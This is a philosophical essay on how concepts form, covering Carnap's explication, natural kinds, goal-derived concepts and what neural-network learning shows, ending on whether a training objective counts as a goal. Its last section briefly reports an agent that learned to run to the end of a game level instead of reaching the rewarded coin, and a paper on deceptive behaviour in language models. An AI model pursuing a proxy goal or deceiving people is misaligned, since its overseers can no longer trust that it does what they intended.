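The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one "explication". Thomasson writes in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering* that Carnap thought philosophers could help scientists by making concepts such as "temperature" and "species" more precise and more useful for stating laws. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap required the new concept to be similar to the old one (though not necessarily very similar), exact, fruitful, and as simple as the other requirements allow. One of his examples goes from "warm", which only classifies things, to "warmer", which ranks them, to "temperature", which gives them a number.

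Explication fits Chang's history well, and its requirement of similarity plays much the same role as the principle of respect. But it describes the result better than the process. Someone carrying out an explication compares the old concept with a proposed new one. De Luc could not do this with absolute temperature, because the theory that defines it did not exist yet.

Carnap's account also raises a difficulty for the goal-first view. P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one can change the subject. If Thomson replaced the old concept of heat, then the objective definition belongs to a different concept. A goal-first theorist who says that a practical concept acquires a definition has to explain why it is still the same concept.

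### Fish, weeds and neutrinos

Carnap also used "fish" as an example. People once applied the word to almost any animal that lived in water, which suited those who caught them. Zoologists found that a narrower group, without the whales, had much more in common, so they could make more general statements about it. Linnaeus classified whales as mammals in 1758, but many people continued to call them fish. In 1818 a New York merchant refused to pay for the inspection of his whale oil, arguing that the law covered only fish oil. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that whales are not fish, but the jury still found against the merchant.

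The jurors' decision was reasonable, since a state that wants to inspect barrels of oil has little reason to care whether the animal had gills. In 2022 a California court let the state protect bumblebees as fish because the state legislature had defined "fish" to include invertebrates. The zoologists' concept is also less natural than it looked. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a trout, so no group based strictly on descent can contain all the fish and leave out the cow. Excluding whales made the concept more useful for anatomy, but it did not make it the only correct one.

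"Weed" never got an objective definition, though botanists have tried to describe what weeds are like. In 1965 Herbert Baker listed the traits of an ideal weed, such as fast growth and seeds that survive for years in the soil, but a potato growing among carrots can count as a weed without any of them. Botanists also have the concept of a ruderal, a plant that colonises disturbed ground, which they can apply without asking what anyone wants to grow. In effect, the objective part of "weed" became a separate concept, and gardeners kept the old one. Scientists could correct one thermometer against another because thermometers mostly agreed, and closer study reduced the remaining disagreements. But two gardeners who want different things can still disagree about whether a plant is a weed, however closely they study it.

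The concept of the neutrino developed in the opposite order. Some radioactive atoms give off electrons with a range of energies, where physicists had expected a single value. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that a very light, electrically neutral particle was carrying off the missing energy. Physicists had this description 26 years before they detected a neutrino, in 1956. The description didn't mention anybody's purposes, and nobody wanted neutrinos for anything. A goal-first theorist can reply that Pauli wanted to preserve the conservation of energy, but counting a goal like that risks making the view trivially true. If only practical goals count, the neutrino is a clear exception to the view.

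### Was the definition there all along?

A feature-first theorist can accept the history of temperature and still deny that scientists added a definition. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam supplied the argument in the 1970s. People introduce the word "water" by pointing to samples, such as the stuff in a lake, and applying the word to anything else of the same kind. They intend it to refer to whatever shares the samples' hidden structure, even if they don't know that the structure is H₂O. Similarly, someone who learns that her nugget is pyrite says that it was never gold, not that it used to be gold. So "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750, and chemists later discovered what it referred to.

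Putnam imagined a planet where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. He thought that people there in 1750 would have meant something different by "water" than people on Earth did, although nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Kripke similarly held that the sensation of heat is only how we pick out the motion of molecules, and that this motion would still be heat if nobody felt it. If this is right, people's needs may explain why they wanted a word for water or heat, but not what the word refers to.

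Joseph LaPorte replied in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that earlier usage often left the matter open. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen that chemists identified only in 1931. It looks like ordinary water, but it freezes at 3.8°C, and animals die if it replaces too much of the water in their bodies. Chemists count it as a kind of water, but it is hard to see what in the usage of 1750 would have proved them wrong if they had decided otherwise.

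LaPorte also corrected Putnam's account of "jade", which treated it as a word for two minerals that people couldn't tell apart. When jadeite reached China in quantity from Burma in the eighteenth century, carvers who had long worked with nephrite knew that it was different, but it came to be called jade anyway. Jewellers name gems with similar freedom. They distinguish rubies from sapphires by colour, although both are the same mineral, but they call topaz "topaz" whatever its colour.

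Chang made a related case in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012). Water's hidden structure is more complicated than the formula H₂O. Liquid water also contains ions, and its molecules constantly exchange hydrogen atoms, so somebody has to decide how much of this belongs to being water. Chemists also disagreed for about fifty years over whether water was HO or H₂O, with decent reasons on both sides, but by itself this is a weak reply to Kripke and Putnam, who expect people to be ignorant of what their words refer to.

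Putnam conceded something similar when he wrote that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in important physical properties, and that which properties are important depends on our interests. This brings back the problem of weighting properties from Watanabe's theorem. A glass of water is a sample of water, but also of liquid, drink and hydrogen compound, and pointing at it does not settle which kind the speaker means.

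Heat is an awkward example for Kripke. People used "heat" for both temperature and quantity of heat until Joseph Black distinguished the two in the 1760s. A spoonful of boiling water is hotter than a warm bath, but the bath would melt far more ice. If "heat" had a definite reference all along, it is hard to see whether it was temperature or quantity of heat.

The objection still has some force. Given how people already used the word "gold" in 1750, nobody could have made pyrite into gold by calling it gold. Gold's hidden structure and the word's earlier usage ruled out many definitions but left others open, so scientists partly discovered the definition and partly chose it. This supports the feature-first theory less than its defenders wanted, but it also means that goals don't settle what "gold" refers to.

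### Scientific concepts that stay tied to goals

Some concepts may stay tied to goals even in a mature science. De Benedetto (2024), in *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts*, argues that twentieth-century philosophers assumed theoretical concepts such as "force" and "gene" work like "dog", in that they have stable content, cover things because of their properties, and exist mainly to represent something. De Benedetto thinks several theoretical concepts work more like "things to take on vacation", a goal-derived category that Barsalou studied, because scientists construct them by modifying older concepts to solve a problem and use them differently in different applications. For example, James Clerk Maxwell wanted a single account of electric and magnetic forces, and arrived at the concept of a field by recombining ideas from the mechanics of fluids and machines.

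"Hardness" is probably his best example. A car tyre, a pane of glass, a diamond and a chrome knife can all be typical hard things, although they have little in common. Each does well on a test that suits its material, such as scratching for minerals or pressing a small ball into the surface for metals. Anyone can apply these tests without asking about purposes, so "hardness" came closer to an objective definition than "weed" did. But the tests still measure different things, whereas thermometers converged on a single quantity.

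De Benedetto's evidence comes from historical and philosophical case studies. He offers no experiments in which scientists rate examples, as Barsalou's students did. "Hardness" could also be one word for several concepts, each grouping things by a shared property in the ordinary way. Many of the goals he cites, such as finding the unit of heredity, are epistemic.

He does not claim that all scientific concepts are goal-derived, and he lists "temperature", "energy", "acid" and "neutrino" among those that look like ordinary taxonomic concepts. He seems undecided about temperature, since he also includes it among the terms whose purpose stayed the same while scientists' theories about it changed. Both descriptions could be true at different times. The concept would then have begun with a purpose and ended with a stable definition, as the goal-first view predicts.

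### How old concepts shape new evidence

Scientists who revise a concept have to rely on evidence that they or others gathered while using it. Dubova and Goldstone (2023), in *Carving joints into nature*, describe several ways this can bias the result. People who have learned a category tend to see its members as more alike than they otherwise would. Researchers take more care when measuring the properties that a concept makes relevant, and in experiments they treat things that fall under the same concept as interchangeable. Before chemists widely recognised the importance of isotopes in the 1940s, they didn't mind which isotope of an element they used, so they could not have told from their records whether it mattered.

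In medicine and psychology, a concept can change the things it describes. Doctors sent tuberculosis patients to live together in sanatoriums, where they adapted to a way of life that the diagnosis had created. Some resisted going home after they recovered.

In the worst case, a concept influences the evidence, and the evidence then seems to confirm the concept. Dubova and Goldstone mention questionnaires for major depression that researchers had used interchangeably, although several shared only 12% of their symptoms. But a concept's influence on the evidence can also help. Chemists used the periodic table to decide where to look, and some of what they found led them to revise the table. Dubova and Goldstone count thermometry as a success of this kind, though they warn that researchers can usually tell the good cases from the bad only in hindsight.

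The difference between thermometers and the depression questionnaires may be that people noticed disagreements between thermometers more easily. They could put two thermometers in the same bath and see whether the readings matched. De Luc expected boiling water to have a fixed temperature, but saw in his own flask how far it could vary. Two questionnaires can both produce a score for "depression" while covering different things, and the shared name makes the mismatch harder to notice.

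This gives the goal-first side a subtler argument than the one about order. If people first drew a concept's boundaries for a practical purpose, scientists may later collect evidence using those boundaries and arrive at a definition that looks independent of the purpose but isn't. The argument is plausible for psychiatric diagnoses, which doctors first drew up to treat people. It is weak for temperature, because evidence led scientists to reject so many of the early standards.

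### Objects before uses

Jessica Taylor, who has worked on the theory of AI, proposes a sequence that begins with perception rather than purpose. She draws on *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), in which the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith tried to explain how anyone comes to have a world of objects. In her account, a baby starts with raw perceptions, much like the pixels of an image. It finds shapes in them, then notices that some shapes persist over time. When a blue circle leaves the baby's view and comes back looking the same, treating it as one object is simpler than treating it as two unrelated appearances.

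Taylor calls this process stabilisation. When you shake your head, the image of everything in the room sweeps across your eyes, but the room seems to stay still. You could describe this as hundreds of objects moving the same way at once or, much more briefly, as one head moving. She compares this to the move from Earth-centred to Sun-centred astronomy, which also explained many apparent motions by a few real ones. The shorter description includes something new, a viewer with a position in the room, so the idea of one's own point of view develops together with the idea of a stable world.

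The lukewarm basin fits this sequence well. The water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other. Someone who supposes that the basin has a single temperature, and that her hands have adapted to different ones, can explain both sensations without wanting the water to be any particular temperature. Taylor's account therefore offers a feature-first explanation of how people got from sensation to an objective property.

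However, it relies on one description being simpler than another, and, as with "white" and "matched", that depends on the language the learner uses to describe things. A baby who had to describe everything relative to her own eyes might not find the still room simpler. Smith's account also supports the feature-first view less than Taylor's use of it suggests, because Smith held that objects emerge partly from what a subject does to keep track of things. A creature with needs is likely to work harder to keep track of some things than others.

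Taylor also assumes that babies have to learn that objects still exist when out of sight. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that rotated backwards towards a box hidden behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space the box occupied, which suggests that they expected the box to still be there. They had nothing to gain from the box, so the result does not support the goal-first view. But if infants expect this so early, some of the stability Taylor wants to explain may be innate.

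## Concepts from the statistics of features

If concepts come from observed features, a learner needs some process for getting from particular things to a general kind. The British empiricists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries called this process abstraction and disagreed about how it worked. Research on neural networks has since produced models of it that people can inspect and, in simple cases, solve exactly.

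### Locke's triangle

John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle is difficult to form. It has to cover equilateral, right-angled and scalene triangles, so he described it as "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked this description and doubted that anybody could have such an idea. Berkeley and David Hume thought that people reason about triangles by picturing a particular one and letting it stand for the rest. But this works only if people ignore its irrelevant features, such as its size, and can think of other suitable examples. Hume attributed that ability to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

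The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Empiricism without Magic* that deep convolutional networks, which recognise objects in photographs, show how abstraction can work. Recognising objects is difficult because a chair seen from the front may have less in common with the same chair seen from behind than with a small table. Size, position and angle, which engineers call nuisance variables, vary within almost every kind of thing.

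In a comparison Buckner borrows from neuroscience, every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. The images of chairs form one sheet in this space and the images of tables form another, and the two are crumpled together like paper in a ball. Each layer of the network unfolds the ball a little, until a flat cut can separate chairs from tables.

Filtering and pooling account for most of the unfolding. A filter moves across the image and responds wherever a particular small pattern appears, such as a vertical edge. A pooling unit then combines the responses from several neighbouring positions, for example by passing on the strongest, so its output stays the same if the edge moves slightly. Filters in the next layer respond to patterns in these outputs, such as corners, and further layers respond to patterns in those. Engineers took the idea from the visual cortex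 of cats, where David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells that seemed to perform these two operations.

On this account, Locke was roughly right. The network's general idea of a triangle is a region of the space, which contains triangles of every shape without being a picture of any of them. Buckner adds that if a system could run the same steps in reverse, it could produce particular triangles from the region, which would do the work Hume assigned to a magical faculty.

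Buckner thinks learners need some inborn mechanisms, but that most of these are general enough to work for chairs, faces and the board game Go. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on his later book, calls this position "DoGMA", short for "Domain General Modular Architecture".

Which differences count as nuisances depends on the task. Rotation is a nuisance when looking for chairs, but it is the only difference between a 6 and a 9. The networks that are best at finding chairs have usually learned from photographs that people labelled "chair", so they learned which differences to ignore from those labels. A network that formed categories without anyone naming them would better support the feature-first view.

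### Why broad kinds come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network of this sort. It receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties, such as flying. Nobody tells it that a canary is an animal. The network has two layers of adjustable weights and only multiplies and adds, which makes it simple enough to solve mathematically.

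Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share six properties, such as growing. The animals share three more, such as moving about, the plants share three others, and each item has two of its own. Saxe and colleagues break the correlations between items and properties into "modes", using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

association of property m with item i = Σ s · u(m) · v(i)

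The sum has one term for each mode. In each term, v(i) is the item's position on some distinction, u(m) is how strongly the property goes with one side of it, and s is the mode's strength. A mode is stronger when more items and properties vary together. In suitable units, this example has modes with strengths of 4, 2 and 1.

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
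| What all four share | + | + | + | + | 4 |
| Animal or plant | + | + | − | − | 2 |
| Canary or salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak or rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 |

Training starts with very small weights. If a is how much of a mode the network has learned so far, it grows from almost zero to s at a rate of

2a(s − a) / τ

where τ depends on the size of the training steps. The a in front is there because the network has two layers, and each can improve only as far as the other already passes something on. Progress on a mode is therefore very slow at first, then sudden, then slow again as a approaches s. The time it takes is about

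t = (τ / s) · ln(s / ε)

where ε is the small value at which a starts, and also how close to s it must get to count as learned. With τ at 100 passes through the data and ε at 0.001, the modes with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 take about 207, 380 and 691 passes. Halving the strength nearly doubles the time. The network therefore learns what living things have in common, then the difference between animals and plants, and only then the difference between a canary and a salmon.

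This order depends on having two layers. A single-layer network would need about 829, 760 and 691 passes for the same modes, so it would learn all the distinctions at about the same time.

The two-layer network also becomes temporarily more wrong about whether a salmon can fly. When it has learned only what all four items share, its estimate that a salmon can fly is 0.25, because one item in four flies. After it learns to separate animals from plants, the estimate rises to 0.5, because one of the two animals flies. It falls to 0 only when the network learns to tell canaries from salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who insist that worms have bones, though nobody has taught them this and they cannot have seen it.

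The theory fits much research on children, who generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones. It fits less well with the infants who could tell cats from dogs at three or four months. But those infants had just seen a dozen cats in a row, so the experiment may have made a fine distinction prominent. The theory can also account for Rosch's basic level. If birds differ sharply enough from fish, the distinction between them can be stronger than the one between animals and plants.

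The model also resolves an old objection to Rosch's account. A learner seems to need to know a category's members to work out which features matter, and to know which features matter to identify the members. The network adjusts its estimates of both together, much as one can solve for two unknowns using two equations when neither equation is enough by itself.

Saxe and colleagues even calculate when a category is too faint to find. Its coherence is

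C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · K / √N

Here p is how often members have the category's features, and q is how often features appear otherwise. K is the number of members times the number of the category's features, and N is the number of all items times the number of all features. The network learns a category only if its coherence, C, is above 1. In a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network will learn it. If the category had 20 items and the same number of features, its coherence would be about 0.63, and the network would not learn it however long it trained.

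This gives a fairly exact meaning to the claim that the world contains clusters. It also suggests why "weed" is different. Weeds probably share too few features for such a network to group them, unless the data included several features based on gardeners' complaints.

The order in which the network learns distinctions therefore depends on the list of properties. If the list included every possible class as a property, all distinctions between items would be equally strong, as Watanabe's theorem suggests, and the network would learn none of them before the others. Saxe and colleagues take the list as given. A child's senses may supply something like it, but their model does not show that. They acknowledge that a network this simple captures only a small part of what people do with concepts.

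### Video from a child's head

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported training a network on data closer to a child's experience. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one boy, Sam, wore on his head from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months, with transcripts of what people said to him. The video covered only about 1% of his waking life in that period. Training adjusted the network so that its representation of a video frame was close to its representation of the words somebody spoke at that moment, and far from its representation of other words.

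The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the same recordings. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It also did better than chance with photographs of unfamiliar objects on a plain background, but scored only about 35%.

The network had no reward and no built-in knowledge of objects. But Sam's parents had supplied the words, and a parent who calls different objects "ball" has already grouped them. Someone who thinks concepts come from goals could argue that the network learned concepts people had already formed for their own purposes, just as it might learn the concept of a weed from gardeners' sentences.

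A study by Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake, also from 2024, is better evidence because it used no words. They trained networks on 200 hours of video from one child's camera, using only self-supervised learning. In tests such as recognising objects, the best of these networks did about 70% as well, on average, as a strong network trained on a standard collection of labelled photographs. The networks also learned some broad categories. But researchers usually run such tests by training a small classifier on top of the network with labelled examples, so success shows that the network's representations make the categories easy to find, not that the network already treated cups, for example, as one kind of thing.

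Later work has partly filled this gap. In 2025, Xueyi Ke and colleagues examined the network from the study of Sam and found units that responded to kinds of objects whose names were not in its vocabulary, so its visual part had apparently learned to group some objects without words for them. The same year, Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with recordings of three children, using automatic transcripts. Networks learned words from each child's recordings, so the original result was not unique to Sam.

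In another 2025 study, Alvin Tan and colleagues measured how often the things adults mention are in a child's view, and found that clear matches are rarer than in the captioned pictures engineers normally use. A child who hears "ball" may well be looking at the floor. This makes learning from what is in view harder than it appears in tests on well-chosen frames, though the mismatch affects learning names more than forming visual groups.

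### How the features follow the target

All these networks had a target, whether it was a list of properties, a word or part of a video. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022; later version 2024), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed a formula for how the target influences what a network learns.

The formula uses the gradient of the network's output, ∇f(x), which lists how much the output would change if each feature of the input x changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by itself gives a square table. The entry in row i and column j is the sensitivity to feature i times the sensitivity to feature j. The average of these tables over the n training examples is the average gradient outer product:

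G = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

Suppose the inputs are plants with two features, leaf width (x₁) and petal length (x₂). One network learns the target y = x₁. Its output changes one for one with leaf width and not at all with petal length, so its gradient is always (1, 0). G therefore has a 1 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere. Another network is trained on the same plants but learns y = x₂. Its gradient is always (0, 1), so the 1 in G is in the bottom right corner.

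Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that training makes WᵀW, where W is the grid of weights in each layer, proportional to this table G, computed with that layer's input as x. This matters for concepts because WᵀW determines how far apart two inputs are once the layer has processed them, by supplying the weights in the distance formula.

| | Leaf width | Petal length | Distance from plant A if y = x₁ | Distance from plant A if y = x₂ |
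|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant B | 2 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Plant C | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The network that learned leaf width treats A and B as identical, while the one that learned petal length treats A and C as identical. The plants are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the target.

Real networks behave similarly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces to detect a smile, a necktie, rosy cheeks or a five o'clock shadow. The first layer emphasised different features depending on the task, and the correlation between WᵀW and G was at least 0.97 each time. Across 121 other classification tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85.

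The target sets what a network has to predict, but regularities in the data can determine which features it uses. One network that learned to detect lipstick in photographs was about 91% accurate, and the researchers expected it to use the lips. When they replaced the lips in every test picture with one person's lips, accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points. When they replaced the area around the eyes, it fell by 27 points. Presumably people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too, and the eyes were easier to use.

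The researchers also built G into an older kind of learning program that compares examples by a fixed measure of distance. The new version makes predictions, calculates G, uses it to reweight the features and repeats the process. Reweighting raised average accuracy on the 121 tasks from 83.8% to 85.4%, and the program beat the other methods they compared. The gain was small, so most of the program's success did not depend on fitting the features to the target. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists later uses of this kind of program, including monitoring and steering other AI models.

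The formula does not always hold, however. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case where it fails. The target was y = 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every input was (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, a small change to either x₃ or x₄ alone does not affect y because the other is 0, so G contains almost nothing but x₁ and x₂. But the network needs larger weights for x₃ and x₄, because on the rare inputs where they affect y, their effect is fifty times as large. The match between G and WᵀW was below 0.07, where 1 is perfect.

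Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived another formula, which is exact once training has finished, if the training also penalises large weights. It weights a layer's inputs by their influence on the training error rather than on the output, and its match in the same case was 0.994. They also explain why the older formula is usually close. The new formula still depends on the target, because the training error is measured against it.

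So the goal-first side is right that the data alone need not determine which features count. Leaf width mattered for one network and not for the other, although both were given the same plants. Anyone who thinks that features group into concepts regardless of what the learner is trying to predict has to explain this difference.

A learner can use its own observations as the target, so the weights need not come from anything like a need. A network that has to predict both leaf width and petal length gets a table with 1 in both corners, so both features count equally. The model of Saxe and colleagues had a similarly broad target, and the strengths of its modes depended on which properties occurred together. As the target gets broader, the weights depend less on the target and more on the data. Many practical needs, such as telling which mushrooms are safe to eat, give narrow targets, but an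 infant watching a room has hardly any reason to predict one thing in it and ignore the rest.

The plant example also starts with leaf width and petal length already separate in the input, so the target only determines which of them the system uses. In a deep network, the target can help build new features from pixels, but only from patterns the pixels contain. Whether a network that learns a target thereby has a goal is a separate question.

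### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Jesse Lopes argues that a network may not have concepts even if it puts similar things close together. Lopes uses an objection that Edmund Husserl raised against the empiricists in *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901).

A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another. Someone who calls these respects "colour" and "shape" is already using general concepts, which abstraction was supposed to explain. To avoid this circle, an empiricist has to explain each respect as another similarity. She might say that the red triangle and the red square resemble each other in the same way as earlier pairs of red things did. But then she has to say in what respect those resemblances are alike, and so on without end. Lopes thinks convolutional networks have the same problem, because each layer finds similarities among the similarities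 that the previous layer found.

Lopes also draws on Quine, who held that thinking about objects requires the ability to count them and to ask whether this is the same dog as yesterday or another one just like it, as well as the ability to notice likenesses. A learner that could only notice likenesses might register "more dog" the way people register more water. Lopes concludes that to have real concepts, networks would need a separate system of symbols, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called a language of thought. On this proposal, learning from similarity brings a person close to a kind such as "cat", which triggers a symbol that stands for cats exactly.

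The regress is the weaker part of the argument. Describing a respect in which things are similar requires a concept of it, but a mechanism can respond to that respect without describing it. A coin-sorting machine separates coins by width without having a concept of width. Similarly, the network that learned y = x₁ compares plants by leaf width because its weights for petals are zero. The regress stops at those weights, which training set by reducing error, without needing a prior concept of a leaf.

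Lopes could reply that the coin-sorter proves his point, since it obviously has no concepts. Whether this reply works depends largely on what having a concept requires. Buckner claims only that networks explain how an individual learner groups things. He says he is not trying to explain concepts in the logician Gottlob Frege's sense, which different people can share and which have objective standards of correctness. If an individual's way of grouping things is enough for a concept, pigeons and some networks probably have concepts.

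The point about objects is harder to answer. Two new mugs from the same box may share every feature a camera can record, even though one is mine and the other is yours. People tell them apart by following where each one goes. A network that learns from separate photographs never has to do this, though one that learns from video might. But Orhan and Lake found that even their best networks focused less on objects than networks trained on labelled photographs.

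This is a gap in the case for the feature-first view, but it doesn't favour the goal-first view. Someone who only wants milk from Dharmakīrti's cows need not care whether she is milking the same cow as yesterday. Some goals, such as looking after one's own child, do require keeping track of individuals, but they already involve the idea of the same individual.

### Watching and acting

A learner can also find out only so much by watching. Suppose a network is trained on video of a garden where the gardener waters only wilting plants. It will learn that watering cans appear alongside wilting, and it might group them with drought and disease. Someone who watered some of the wilting plants at random and left the others alone would soon discover that water revives them. Video of the plants recovering would help the network, but it would not show whether they would have recovered anyway in the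 cool of the evening.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe several weaknesses of learning from observation, which they call System A. It has difficulty separating causes from correlations, depends on people to choose its data and decide what it should predict, and cannot look for data it lacks. Learning from action, which they call System B, avoids some of these problems but needs a huge number of attempts and a clearly specified reward. It also works poorly when there are many possible actions, as there are for a robot with dozens of joints.

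They therefore propose combining observation and action, because observation can provide a compact description of the world to act on. In one experiment they cite, a self-supervised network compressed the screens of Atari games, and a program that learned to play from the compressed version did as well as one whose designers had written out the state of the game by hand. This is close to what the feature-first view describes, since the program used regularities in the images to pursue a reward.

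Action can help observation too. A learner can turn its head or pick something up to collect data it would otherwise never see. It can also look longest at whatever it predicts badly.

Infants seem to learn some concepts from the statistics of features from the start. Dupoux and colleagues cite findings that six-month-olds can distinguish one monkey's face from another's, as they can with human faces, but have largely lost the ability with monkeys by nine months. The obvious explanation is that most infants see many human faces and few monkeys. But newborns also turn towards faces and voices, so they have some influence over what they see most.

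The same applies to the head-camera studies. The networks learned passively and formed their groups without any interest in balls or cats. But Sam had such interests, and he chose much of what the networks learned from, because his camera turned with him towards whatever interested him. A camera fixed to his pushchair would have recorded different things, from less convenient angles.

Dupoux and colleagues add a controller, System M, to coordinate the two systems. It would monitor signals such as uncertainty, prediction error and pain, and determine from moment to moment whether the learner should watch, act or replay old memories. Engineers currently make these choices in advance, for example by training a language model first on text and then with rewards. Because that order is an engineering choice, it provides little evidence about how concepts have to form.

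Dupoux and colleagues call their proposal a "blueprint", and nobody has built the whole system yet. It is also unclear how the system would start learning, because observation depends on action for good data, action depends on observation for a usable description of the world, and the controller depends on signals from both. They suggest that evolution solved this problem for animals by giving them a working starting point, and they think the controller's basic rules may be innate as well. Quine also appealed to evolution to explain what the individual could not have learned.

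If learning works like this, a learner's goals can affect its concepts by changing what it observes, even when it forms groups purely from statistics. A child who loves dogs will look at more dogs than a child who is afraid of them, and will probably learn to tell terriers from spaniels sooner. But she can learn this only because terriers and spaniels differ in ways she can see.

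## Whether a training objective is a goal

A network that learns to predict leaf width weights its features differently from one that learns to predict petal length. This is evidence for the goal-first view only if a training objective is a kind of goal. Every trained network has an objective, so if objectives are goals, every concept a network learns serves a goal. If they aren't, many networks have no goals and must acquire any concepts they have in some other way.

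### Three things people call a machine's goal

When engineers talk about an AI system's goal, they may mean what they want from it, the quantity the training algorithm raises or lowers, or something the trained system itself pursues.

What a designer wants can be hard to turn into a training objective. Suppose a gardener has a robot that plants two beds, one north and one south. She wants beans in one and peas in the other, but doesn't mind which goes where. She gives the robot points for each bed separately, depending on what it plants there. No set of points will make both of the plans she likes score higher than both of the plans she dislikes. Between them, her two good plans put each crop in each bed once, and so do her two bad plans, all beans and all peas. The two pairs therefore have the same total score.

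Abel and Ho report a general theorem of this kind for rewards that depend only on the current situation. The gardener could avoid the problem by scoring both beds together, but she would have to notice it first. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the assumption that every goal amounts to maximising a reward as one of the field's dogmas.

A trained system may also pursue something other than its training objective. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had apparently learned to head for the end of the level rather than the coin.

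Some trained systems may not have goals. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, distinguishes having a goal from having a function. A heart's function is to pump blood, which it can do well or badly, but it isn't an agent and doesn't pursue anything. Butlin thinks the same is true of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet learned from labelled examples, and its answer about one photograph had no effect on which photograph came next, so it could not learn to give an answer for the sake of what would follow.

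DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari games, could. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future score after taking action a in state s, and corrects the estimate by

error = R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the best action there, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that going right earns 1 point and ends the game, while going left earns nothing but leads to a door worth 10. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, and that the program has learned what the door is worth but its estimate for going left is still 0. The error for going left is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the program raises that estimate towards 9 and comes to choose left over right. It goes left because of where that leads, which is what Butlin means by having a goal.

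| System | What its designers wanted | What training adjusted it towards | What it pursues, according to Butlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Accurate labels for photographs | The label people had given | Nothing |
| A text predictor | A basis for many language tasks | The next word in existing text | Nothing |
| DQN | A program that could learn many games | A higher score | A higher score |

As with AlexNet, a text predictor's guesses during training don't change its next input. When people use one to write a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it never learned to choose words for their effect on later input.

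Chatbots are harder to classify, since developers also train them with rewards. According to Butlin, a program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best has no goal, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A chatbot rewarded for each reply is in much the same position if the whole reply counts as one choice, but if each word counts as a choice, earlier words change the situation for later ones. A model rewarded for finishing a long task on a computer more clearly has a goal. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* attributes a richer kind of agency to systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead.

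*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which requires that an agent's behaviour be driven by an objective belonging to the agent. The paper argues that no existing experiment on deceptive behaviour in language models has shown this. If an experimenter gives a model an aim and the model deceives somebody to achieve it, the aim may have come entirely from the experimenter. That warning is fair, but an objective can belong to a system even though something outside the system put it there, just as people's hunger is their own even though it came from natural selection.

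### Functions without goals

Perhaps a system can have concepts without goals, as long as it has functions. Teleological theories of content imply roughly this. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed one of the best known of these theories in 1984.

These theories try to explain how a mental state can be wrong. Suppose a state in a network becomes active whenever the network receives a picture of a dog, and also when it receives a picture of a horse in poor light. The network seems to have mistaken the horse for a dog, which requires the state to mean only "dog". If the state instead means whatever activates it, it means "dog or badly lit horse", and there was no mistake. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply this "disjunction problem", which comes from Jerry Fodor, to claims about what neural networks represent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language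 Models* (2026) similarly warns that a match between a network's states and the world doesn't show that the network represents the world.

Millikan answers that a state represents what it has the function of representing, and that its function depends on what it was selected for. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland that is too damaged to secrete melatonin but still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a state with the function of indicating dogs is in error when a horse sets it off.

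Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI, proposes that a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately. Paris and a map of Paris match each other equally well, but only the map is about the other. Demski attributes this to the mapmaker having adjusted the map to fit the city. Similarly, a training algorithm adjusts the network to fit the data and leaves the data unchanged. Demski expects accuracy to be useful for many other purposes, but he allows that a process optimising for accuracy alone could still produce beliefs.

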